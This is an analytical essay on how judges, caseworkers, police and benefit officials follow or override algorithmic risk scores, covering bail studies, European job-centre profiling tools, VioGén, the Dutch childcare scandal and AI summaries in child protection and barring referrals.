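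In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in bail, sentencing and parole, and concluded that risk assessment has had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They gave weight to the Dane County trial, which found no significant change in judges' error rates, and to the high override rates in several studies.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower when risk assessment was used. That would reduce an incarceration rate of 50 percent to about 39 percent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller.

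Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and they acknowledge that their choice of studies may have affected their conclusions. Most of the research comes from the United States and covers only a few tools. Their reference list also omits Albright's study and Stevenson's work on Kentucky. Including these would probably not overturn their conclusion, since the gains in Kentucky were large at first and then faded. But it would show that the answer depends on when researchers measure the effect and whether the tool makes a recommendation.

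The review also finds no evidence that judges rely too much on algorithms, partly because the algorithms' influence in Virginia declined over time. But a judge who overrides most recommendations can still follow a mistaken one. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl found evidence of this in 2012 when they studied sentencing guidelines, which are simpler than most risk scores. They looked at cases in which officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence and nobody had caught the mistake. Errors that raised the recommendation led to longer sentences for some defendants, and errors that lowered it led to shorter ones.

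## How closely do job centres, police, immigration and benefit offices follow their systems?

Reported rates of departing from the software's results vary even more in other public services than among bail judges. In job centres, where caseworkers decide what help an unemployed person gets, staff departed from fewer than 1 percent of results in one national system and 88 percent in another.

### Job centres in Poland and Switzerland

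Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people with a scoring tool in 2014. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software scored the answers to 24 questions and put each person in one of three profiles. Profile 2 gave access to the widest range of help. About a third of people were put in profile 3, with no right of appeal. This profile excluded them from the regular programmes and left most of them with no support.

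Counsellors could change the profile, but ministry figures published in 2015 show that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Many evidently knew how to override the software, since 49.3 percent had changed a profile at least once, but they rarely did so. The average counsellor had 234 clients in 2014. If each client was profiled once, that makes about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or just under three for each counsellor who made any.

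The 0.58 percent leaves out everything counsellors decided before the software calculated a result. They filled in 16 of the 24 answers themselves after an interview, and the ministry advised them not to show clients the possible answers. One question asked what made it difficult to take up work, and homelessness wasn't among the 22 possible answers. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" for a homeless client. Others kept asking until a listed answer seemed to fit, or made sure the client ended up in profile 3 whatever the score. Counsellors could steer the result and still appear to agree with it, like the American caseworkers who exaggerated children's needs on a form.

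AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes large differences in how job centres used the profiling tool. In many areas the computer effectively decided, in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, and some staff adjusted the outcome to what the client wanted. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, so low override rates don't imply much faith in the tool. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. Job centres stopped using it in 2019, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020).

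Swiss caseworkers did the opposite. In 2005 the government tested software that predicted how many months of stable employment a jobseeker would have over the next year after starting each type of programme. For one example jobseeker, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner randomly gave 146 of 283 caseworkers access to these predictions (*Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, 2009). They also calculated predictions for the other caseworkers' clients but kept them hidden.

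Jobseekers got the programme with the highest prediction in 12 percent of cases, whether or not their caseworker had access to the predictions. Picking at random from the six to eight options would have matched the highest prediction about 13 to 17 percent of the time. The 12 percent figure covers 16,566 jobseekers whose caseworkers had access and 14,977 whose caseworkers did not. It leaves out Geneva, where staff hardly ever opened the predictions.

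Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37 percent of jobseekers, and 21 never opened any. Even when caseworkers did look, Behncke and colleagues found no clear effect on the choice of programme. The trial excluded caseworkers who had refused in advance to take part, so those who remained were probably more willing than average.

The researchers suggest that caseworkers either trusted their own experience more or saw the software as a threat to their independence. Caseworkers may also have had different goals from those the software was designed to meet. In a survey of Swiss caseworkers, around 40 percent said their main goal for low-qualified clients was to improve the client's personal situation. Only 25 percent chose a rapid return to work, which is the priority under Swiss law. A caseworker focused on the client's personal situation could believe every prediction and still choose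 a different programme.

The two countries also differed in what happened if staff did nothing. In Poland, the computed profile took effect unless a counsellor changed it, while in Switzerland the caseworker had to choose a programme and could do so without opening the predictions.

### What counts as a departure in Sweden?

The Swedish employment service uses a tool that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months without help. The caseworker doesn't see the score, only a recommendation that the jobseeker search independently, get job-search assistance from a private provider, or get more intensive support. Rambjer's *Prediction versus Discretion* (2025) analysed 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. The caseworkers departed from the recommendation on whether a jobseeker should search independently or enter any kind of programme in 13.5 percent of cases on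 average.

This rate is less modest than it looks, because the software recommended independent search about 91 percent of the time. A caseworker who ignored the software and told everyone to search independently would have departed from its recommendations in only 9 percent of cases. About 87 percent of jobseekers ended up searching independently. Together, these figures imply that caseworkers overturned roughly 9 percent of the recommendations for independent search and more than half of those for a programme.

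That last figure may be too high. The records didn't include the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer inferred it, mostly from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. If a caseworker followed a recommendation for intensive support but the course started late, the case could count as a departure.

The official log would have been much less accurate. Caseworkers had to record a reason only when they departed from a recommendation for job-search assistance, and they recorded 3,161 such departures. Rambjer's rate implies about 17,600 departures in total. Counting only the recorded ones would have given a rate of about 2 percent. Caseworkers could also correct a jobseeker's details and run the algorithm again, which could turn a disagreement into an agreement. The service replaced this version of the algorithm in April 2023 because it performed poorly.

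Managers' impressions may be no better than the log as a guide to how much caseworkers rely on a tool. *Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken* (2014) examined an earlier Swedish assessment tool and found that local managers thought caseworkers gave its result more weight than the caseworkers said they did. Less experienced caseworkers used the tool more, similar to the junior screeners in Allegheny County who followed their score more closely.

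### Domestic violence and the Spanish police

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer asks her a fixed series of questions and enters the answers into a program called VioGén. The program rates her risk of further abuse from none to extreme, as The New York Times explains in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Her protection depends on this rating, ranging from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

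Officials told The New York Times that police officers accept VioGén's computed risk level about 95 percent of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure and concludes that the police leave the decision to an algorithm. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces a 95 percent figure to a 2014 study, so the officials may have been repeating a rate that was ten years old.

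The figure may also count disagreement in only one direction. AlgorithmWatch describes the override as a power to raise the score, and a text in the AI Incident Database about the audit treats the other 5 percent as increases. If officers could not lower the score, cases where they thought it was too high would count as agreement.

The deaths of women with low scores have drawn most of the criticism. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. This is alarming, but it doesn't show whether the scores were inaccurate or officers relied on them too much unless we also know how common low scores were among all the women assessed. If 80 percent of them had such scores and the scores were no better than chance,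 women with those scores would account for 80 percent of the killings, so 56 percent would be an improvement.

Officers raised the score less often when they felt overworked, according to the text in the AI Incident Database. This is better evidence of undue reliance, because being overworked gives an officer no more reason to think the software is right. Spain's interior ministry objected that the audit used only 31 interviews, when police had carried out more than five million assessments, according to an elDiario.es article republished by the AI Incident Database. The objection is fair, but the ministry had refused Eticas access to data that could have settled the question, for instance by allowing a comparison of override rates on busy and quiet days. The government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, so the old rate may not describe what officers do now.

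### Immigration officers

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2013 to help officers decide whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. Reuters reported in 2018 that the agency had removed the tool's option to recommend release, though officers could still release people. A change like this can raise the rate at which officers agree with the tool even if their decisions stay the same, because detaining someone the tool would once have recommended releasing no longer counts as disagreement.

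In Britain, the Home Office has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to suggest which people officials should pursue for enforcement action. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and published in 2024 show that an official who rejected a suggestion had to explain why in writing, while accepting it took one click. If officials rarely rejected suggestions, that could be partly because they wanted to avoid writing an explanation.

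### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many repay childcare benefits they could not afford to return. Some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score benefit applications, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that staff were not told why an application had a high score, so they had nothing specific to check or dispute. The tax authority has since stopped using the model.

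The model helped to choose whom officials checked, but the law and the authority's interpretation of it determined how much a family had to repay. Suppose a family received €10,000 in childcare benefit and could not prove that it had paid €500 of its share of the costs. The authority would demand the whole €10,000 back, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. An official who ignored the score and read the file with an open mind would still have had to demand the full amount.

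Many parents also came under suspicion without the model's involvement. Fraud teams investigated childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used them. The parliamentary inquiry that reported in December 2020 criticised ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself.

Reliance on the score therefore probably partly explains why some families suffered rather than others, and especially why the checks fell heavily on people without Dutch nationality. Harsh rules explain most of the severity. The blame is hard to divide more precisely, because families selected by the model then faced the same rules as everyone else. If staff had overridden the model more often, some families would have been spared, but a proportionate repayment rule would have protected families however officials had found them.

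### Choosing Universal Credit claims to review

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that helps to choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or have low incomes. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), but researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

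Targeted Case Reviews check whether a claimant is getting the right amount of benefit. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a case at risk of being incorrect may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud.

About six weeks before the news report, an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023. The MP also asked how many of those referrals officials had upheld, broken down by protected characteristics such as race and disability. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply, which gave no figures and said it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the test, because a review can uncover fraud but is not a fraud investigation. But the reply was worded too narrowly to cover a model that points staff towards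 a claim.

The promise that staff will decide is also ambiguous. It could mean that they choose whether to open a review, or only what to do after one. In the second case, a claimant would face a review because of the model, and no official could have prevented it.

The department could use the test to measure reliance by including some randomly selected claims and telling reviewers how it had selected each claim for only a random half of all the claims. If reviewers cut payments on model-selected claims more often when they were told the model had selected them, that knowledge would be influencing their decisions.

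### Time, effort and blame

The four systems with a reported rate required different amounts of work from staff who disagreed.

| System | Departures | What staff had to do to depart |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling, 2015 figures | 0.58% | Type a justification, which the software recorded |
| VioGén, 2014 study | About 5% | Raise the score by hand |
| Swedish job centres, 2022 | 13.5% | Give a reason or get a committee's approval in some cases, nothing extra in others |
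| Swiss trial, 2005 | 88% | Nothing |

Staff departed from the recommendations less often where doing so took more work. But four systems are too few to prove much, and they differed in many other ways. Only the Swiss figure has a baseline, and comparing the two shows that the recommendations had no influence. For the other three systems, nobody knows how often staff would have reached the same result without the software.

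Polish counsellors also had very little time for each case. In December 2014 the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch reports that the main reason staff rarely overrode the result was that they had no time to consider cases in detail.

In Sweden, caseworkers said lack of time was one problem with their earlier assessment tool, and many saw little use in it. Busy staff will probably tend to accept the computer's result if it stands unless someone changes it, but they may never look at it if they have to open another program to see it.

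Polish staff also feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override, and the software displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change. Fear of blame is a less convincing explanation for the Spanish figure, because it would give officers good reason to raise a doubtful score. A woman's death would damage an officer's career far more than an unnecessary alarm button would, yet officers rarely raised scores. Perhaps they thought a low computed score would protect them if something went wrong, as a lenient recommendation may protect a judge.

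A prediction can also expose staff to blame. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, job centres tested software that predicted how long each person would stay unemployed, so that caseworkers could help those at risk of a long spell early. Caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their clients. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) studied 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers in 2013 and 2014. Seeing a prediction made caseworkers more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, but mainly with people predicted to be unemployed only briefly, the opposite of what the canton wanted.

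Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were protecting their reputations. If the software predicts 60 days of unemployment and the client is still out of work after 120, a supervisor may ask what the caseworker did wrong. If it predicts 300 days, nobody expects quick results. They did not measure fear of blame directly, but they did test an alternative explanation, that caseworkers simply prefer easy cases. When caseworkers had no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with the clients they expected to find work soon.

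Only one of the four measures of caseworkers' behaviour, meetings, clearly changed, so the result needs to be replicated. It is still striking, because the predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3 percent for the caseworkers' own guesses. An override log would not have recorded this influence, because the software made no recommendation that a caseworker could override.

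## Do departures from the algorithm improve decisions?

An override log records how often staff reject a recommendation, but not whether they were right to reject it. To find that out, researchers need to know what would have happened if staff had followed the recommendation, which is usually unknown.

In bail cases, a court can see whether a released defendant returns to court and avoids rearrest, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because they observe an outcome only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

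Suppose a judge releases eight of ten defendants, and two of the eight miss court or commit a crime. An algorithm would also have released eight, including six of the people the judge released. One of those six missed court or committed a crime. The judge jailed the other two people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved.

| If released, the two detained people would have | Misconduct among the judge's eight | Misconduct among the algorithm's eight |
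|---|---|---|
| both behaved well | 2 (25%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| included one who misbehaved | 2 (25%) | 2 (25%) |
| both misbehaved | 2 (25%) | 3 (37.5%) |

The court's records fit every row, so they can't show whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm. Judges act on private information as well as scores, such as a threat mentioned in a police report. If that information was a good guide, the two detained people were riskier than their scores suggested. Assuming that they would have behaved like released people with the same scores would then make the algorithm look too good.

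Child protection has a similar problem, since a county mostly finds out whether a family needs services by investigating it.

### Scores that were wrong by accident

A software fault in Allegheny County's screening tool made some database queries return zero, so a parent with several past referrals could be scored as if they had none. Researchers later worked out what the scores should have been, so they could identify which scores shown to staff were wrong without relying on what happened to the families afterwards. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to test whether staff overrode wrong scores more often than right ones.

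Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, but only about 30 percent of the others. The investigations also seemed worthwhile, since more than half of those in the too-low group led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others. Staff were also less likely to investigate false alarms. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that the screen labelled "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all cases with that label.

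The researchers suggest that staff could do this because they still had the correct records in another system and many had learned the job before the score existed.

Some of this pattern would also appear if staff ignored the screen. A screener who read only the case file would base decisions on the family's real history, so those decisions would follow the correct score even if the screener never noticed a fault in the one displayed. But staff did not ignore the tool altogether. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 percent of cases that would have qualified for a "mandatory" label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent of such cases.

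A later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares 10,946 referrals from after the launch with 12,680 from before it, controlling for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. It also concedes that the errors were not random, since the facts of the case partly predicted their size. A value wrongly set to zero affects the score only if the family has a record. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have been riskier than other families with the same correct score, and investigations of them did lead to services more often. Their high investigation rate shows that staff used other information, but not that anyone had noticed an error.

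The conclusion about false alarms changed more. Staff investigated wrongly labelled referrals more often than similar referrals without the label, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Only 41 referrals were wrongly labelled, and neither result met the researchers' strict 1 percent threshold for statistical significance, but together they are tentative evidence of automation bias. This is consistent with the earlier figures, because staff can reject mistaken labels more often than correct ones and still follow too many of them.

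The study covers an unusual kind of departure, where incorrect data had changed the score. It is good evidence that experienced staff with access to the full records can limit the damage from a technical fault. Most overrides are of correctly calculated scores, and the study doesn't show whether those overrides improve decisions.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies ordinary overrides. Their 2023 working paper, the source of the figures here, covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges released 54 percent of the people it recommended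 detaining and detained 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing.

A strict judge could have little misconduct to answer for simply because few people go free. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 80 percent who have the lowest scores:

effect of a judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

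Both rates are shares of the people released. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more or fewer of them, gets a result of zero. A positive result means the judge is worse than the algorithm at predicting who will misbehave.

The judge's own rate is in the court records, but the researchers had to estimate the algorithm's rate because judges had detained some of the people with low scores. They used the differences between judges to do this. Judges worked rotating shifts, so it was close to random which judge handled a case at a given time, and each saw a similar mix of defendants.

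Suppose one judge releases 80 percent of the people with scores up to a certain level, and 11 percent of those released misbehave. Another judge releases 90 percent of such people, and 12 percent of those released misbehave. A straight line through these two points reaches 13 percent at a release rate of 100 percent. This is the estimated rate of misbehavior if everyone in the group were released, including the people whom some judges detained.

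The researchers fitted a line like this through the results of all 62 judges for each of a series of score cutoffs. This gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate from just under 70 percent to 100 percent. They then compared each judge with the algorithm and adjusted for the possibility that judges with few cases looked good or bad by luck.

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants released by judges was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Around 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

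The comparison with random choice is the most surprising result, but also one of the least certain. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released misbehaved. The estimated rate for all defendants, which is the rate expected if judges released people at random, is lower, at 14.7 percent. Both figures can be right only if about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, which would mean that judges had, on the whole, jailed the safer defendants. That is possible, but the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so the true rate could plausibly be above 15.9 percent. The comparison with the algorithm is firmer. At a release rate of just over 80 percent, the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate is 13.8 percent, with a standard error of 0.8 points.

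All of these results depend on the lines. If researchers assume nothing about how detained people would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. But the lines don't have to extend far, because at low scores at least one judge usually released everyone. When Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that point, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

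### What the better judges did differently

The better judges had no more experience than the others and did not override the tool less often. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The two groups used the information in the score in similar ways, so the researchers think the difference lay in how judges used private information.

In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to cases in which someone had committed a serious violent offence while on release. After hearing one, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable drop in misconduct.

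These contrasts are less clear than they sound because the data were too noisy to identify individual good judges reliably. The "high-skill" group contains every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, so a judge with an 85 percent chance of being worse would count as high-skill. Still, the differences between judges weren't just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of their cases helped to predict those in the second half.

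This makes it hard to turn the finding into a policy. If a court banned all overrides, it would lose the contribution of its best judges, but it would struggle to identify those judges if it wanted to let only them override.

### What the Dane County trial can and can't measure

In the randomised trial in Dane County, showing the recommendation raised the agreement rate from 69.9 percent to 75.5 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether this extra agreement made decisions more accurate.

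Here, a false negative is a person who gets a signature bond and then commits a new crime, and a false positive is a person who has to post cash bail but would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The records show every false negative but no false positives, because nobody knows what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Apart from chance variation, the trial can still measure exactly how much the recommendation changed both kinds of error.

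Random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number, N, would commit no crime if released on a signature bond. The other figures in this table are invented.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 180 | 185 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 570 | 560 |
| Cash bail, would have committed no crime | N − 570 | N − 560 |

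Whatever N is, showing the recommendation adds 10 false positives and 5 false negatives. We therefore know that it adds 15 errors, even though we don't know the total number of errors with or without it.

In the real data, the judge followed the algorithm more often when shown its recommendation, but the recommendation did not significantly change false negatives, false positives or total errors. It also did not make the judge noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

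This calculation needs few assumptions. The recommendation must affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would be untrue if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores. Seeing a recommendation in one case must also not change how the judge decides later cases.

The trial can only set bounds on how well the algorithm would have done alone, because a judge always made the final decision. Among the cases with a hidden recommendation, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond in 195, and researchers can see how all of these turned out. In another 89, the judge demanded cash bail against the recommendation, so researchers can't see how those cases would have turned out with a signature bond.

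Suppose a quarter of the 195 people committed a new crime. The algorithm would have been right about 49 of them and the judge about 146, a lead of 97 for the judge. That lead would shrink to 8 if the algorithm was right about all 89 of the others, and grow to 186 if it was wrong about all of them. The judge would therefore be ahead by between 1 and 20 percent of the 943 cases. The study's method narrows such ranges by combining information from both halves of the trial, then adds a margin for chance.

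The researchers found that the algorithm alone would have produced substantially more false positives (unnecessary demands for cash bail) than the judge, but generally no significant difference in false negatives (new crimes by people on a signature bond). Which is better overall depends on how bad each error is. The judge clearly does better if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. The algorithm did not clearly do better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

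Someone who thinks a new crime is much worse than needless cash bail could therefore accept the study's results and still not know whether to prefer the judge. The results are also interim, based on around 40 percent of the trial's cases, and Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge.

### Why the two court studies disagree

Most judges did worse than the algorithm in one study, while the judge in the other did better. The results may differ partly because the people and the tools did. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, a study of one judge may have happened to pick one who can. The mid-Atlantic city had also developed its tool on its own defendants and updated it several times.

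The judges there had little chance to learn anything beyond the tool's report. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted under five minutes. The report included some facts that the score left out, such as the person's address and a detailed description of the charges, but many judges seem to have used these badly.

The studies also differed in the decisions and outcomes they examined. Angelova and colleagues looked at whether people were actually released from jail, and counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. In Dane County, the choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, and people given cash bail could still go free by paying it. The main results there cover only new crimes.

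The cutoff probably matters most. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Dane County's recommendations as they stood. The algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge demanded it in 25 percent when deciding without the recommendation. A rule that demands cash bail more often will usually demand it unnecessarily in more cases, however well it ranks people. The mid-Atlantic comparison removes this effect by giving the algorithm the same release rate as the judge.

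Comparing a judge and an algorithm at the same release rate also avoids having to decide whether it is worse to release someone who misbehaves or to detain someone who wouldn't have. Suppose each releases 80 of the same 100 people, and 12 of the people the judge releases misbehave but only 10 of those the algorithm releases do. The judge has then released 68 people who cause no trouble and the algorithm 70, so the judge has also detained two more people needlessly. The algorithm makes fewer errors of both kinds.

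The two findings are compatible because an algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge does and still have a cutoff that makes its recommendations worse than the judge's decisions. A county with such an algorithm might do better to change the cutoff than to abandon the score. The Dane County study can't show whether a new cutoff would work there, because it did not test the algorithm at the judge's own rate of cash bail.

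The researchers also tested replacing the judge with Llama 3, an open-source language model that newer models have since overtaken. It too was harsher than the judge and produced more false positives. But it had only the few facts about each person that the risk score uses, so the result is weak evidence of what a newer model could do with a full case file.

### A trial that used hospital records

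In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills used another method to avoid the problem of selective labels in child protection. They measured children's hospital visits, which hospitals record whether or not the county investigates the family.

The trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. The team screening reports about families could see risk scores for some randomly chosen households but not for others. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again, so the researchers could compare families whose scores were available throughout the trial with families whose scores were hidden throughout.

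Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit that doctors associate with maltreatment, including injuries, assaults and contact with drugs, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for the group with scores. It was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children whom the county removed from home during the trial than for other children, a gap about nine times as large.

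Teams shifted their investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, and these were not always the ones with the highest scores. Teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, and the overall investigation rate stayed at roughly 30 percent.

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' meeting notes. Teams with a score seemed to pay more attention to things the score left out, such as who was living in the home and what had changed recently. The benefits were greatest for complicated reports and for those where staff had written that they were unsure. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could think harder about the new allegation.

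The explanation is plausible, though it seems to conflict with the recorded meetings in Douglas County, where scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The difference may be due to when teams saw the score. The Douglas County teams had already reached a view when they opened it, but in Grimon and Mills's county someone opened it after reading out the allegation, and the team then discussed what to do. Seeing a score early can influence which questions people ask, even if nobody could later identify a decision that it changed.

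There are reasons to be careful with this result. The effect on the index only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of hospital visit before the trial, but not how to combine them into the index. The trial is also part of a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Finally, hospital records are only a rough guide to maltreatment, since most injured children have had an accident.

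The trial's evidence that access to a score helped is more direct than its evidence that departing from the score helped. Testing departures would have required letting the algorithm decide alone for some families, which would have been illegal and impractical. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the scores, or had made investigations mandatory above some cutoff. They conclude that staff with the score would probably have done better than either rule at protecting children and avoiding unequal treatment.

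The Colorado result, if correct, is unusual. A meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found that people working with AI tended to do better than people alone, but worse than the better of people or AI working alone. One reason for the difference may be that the Colorado teams had important information from the new report, while the model used only past records.

### Is the predicted outcome the right standard?

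When researchers call an override wrong, they usually mean that it predicted the algorithm's target outcome less accurately than the algorithm did. This standard is fair only if staff are supposed to care about little besides that outcome.

The standard suits bail fairly well. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law required judges to release most people while keeping misconduct low, and allowed them to consider only facts about a defendant that were relevant to the risk of misconduct. A judge who detained people for other reasons, even well-meaning ones, was breaking the rules. As Angelova and colleagues note, the standard would be much less suitable for sentencing, because sentencing judges may lawfully pursue several aims. Virginia's judges seem to have done so with young defendants.

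Even bail judges might care about some kinds of misconduct more than others, which could make a good judge look unskilled. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, then weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society. With this weighting, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. The judges who were better at predicting misconduct also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so concern for racial fairness probably doesn't explain why the others did badly.

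Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit of their method. They judge a decision by what a person would do on a signature bond, and ignore what the same person would do after paying cash bail. The method therefore counts cash bail as the correct decision for people who would miss court either way, even though it makes no difference for them. A better standard would be whether the decision changes the outcome, but to apply it researchers would have to know how each person would behave under both decisions, which requires stronger assumptions.

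This objection is especially strong in child protection. Suppose one family has a 20 percent chance of serious harm to a child, which an investigation would reduce to 19 percent, perhaps because social workers already visit every week. Another family has an 8 percent chance, which an investigation would reduce to 3 percent. A score that measures risk correctly ranks the first family higher, but a county with time for only one investigation would prevent five times as much harm by choosing the second. Grimon and Mills think staff in their trial may have been making such judgements.

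The law also sometimes requires staff to depart from the score. Staff in the Colorado county had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history and a low score. They were not supposed to investigate a new report that did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if a long history gave the child a high score. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that staff may depart from a score they trust for other reasons, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

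But if staff can defend every override by appealing to an unwritten goal, no evidence could show that they were wrong. An agency that wants to keep discretion and learn from it has to state what else its staff should be trying to achieve, and measure that too. Hospital visits are closer than removals to the harm that child protection is meant to prevent, but they miss neglected children whom nobody takes to a doctor.

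## Do staff rely differently on written AI output than on a score?

Many offices now also give staff text written by AI language models, such as file summaries, draft case notes and answers about benefit rules. Business of Government describes child welfare tools that answer policy questions, condense long case histories and help with documentation, with early versions already running in several US states.

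Staff probably rely on written AI output differently than on a score, because they can disagree with a score more easily than they can question what a summary left out. The direct evidence is thin. None of the studies below compares how the same staff use a score and a summary, and the British government's main trial removed faulty summaries before anyone could rely on them.

### Nothing to override

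Suppose the screener handling the report about the two hungry brothers reads an AI summary of the call that leaves out the younger boy's fear of going home. Nothing on the screen would look wrong, and an override log wouldn't record the mistake because there was no recommendation to reject. This is an error of omission, but it is harder to catch than those in the cockpit experiment, where the gauges stayed in view next to the aid.

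A summary also weakens the usual argument for keeping a person in charge, which is that the worker has information the model lacks. A worker given a risk score can also consider what the caller said, which wasn't in the model's input. But a worker given a summary may learn what the caller said only through the model, and then has little to correct it with unless they go back to the source.

### Summaries of barring referrals

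The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who is barred from working with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Almost 110,000 people are on its barred lists. Employers and others send it referrals about people who may be dangerous. A triage team of about 16 caseworkers first reviews these referrals, handling roughly 1,200 cases a month, or about 75 each.

In October 2026 the DBS published an entry in the government's register of algorithms for a tool that summarises these referrals. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes from the entry. The tool reads the evidence documents and produces a PDF of key points, each cited to its source document. For referrals that arrive through the online portal, the PDF is attached automatically when a caseworker first opens the case, so the caseworker can read it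 before forming a view. The caseworker must still review the evidence, and makes every decision.

The tool uses one AI model to caption images, one to search the documents and one to write the text. Two automated checks then test whether the summary follows from the passages the search found and adds nothing unsupported. Illingworth points out that neither check tests whether the search found the right passages.

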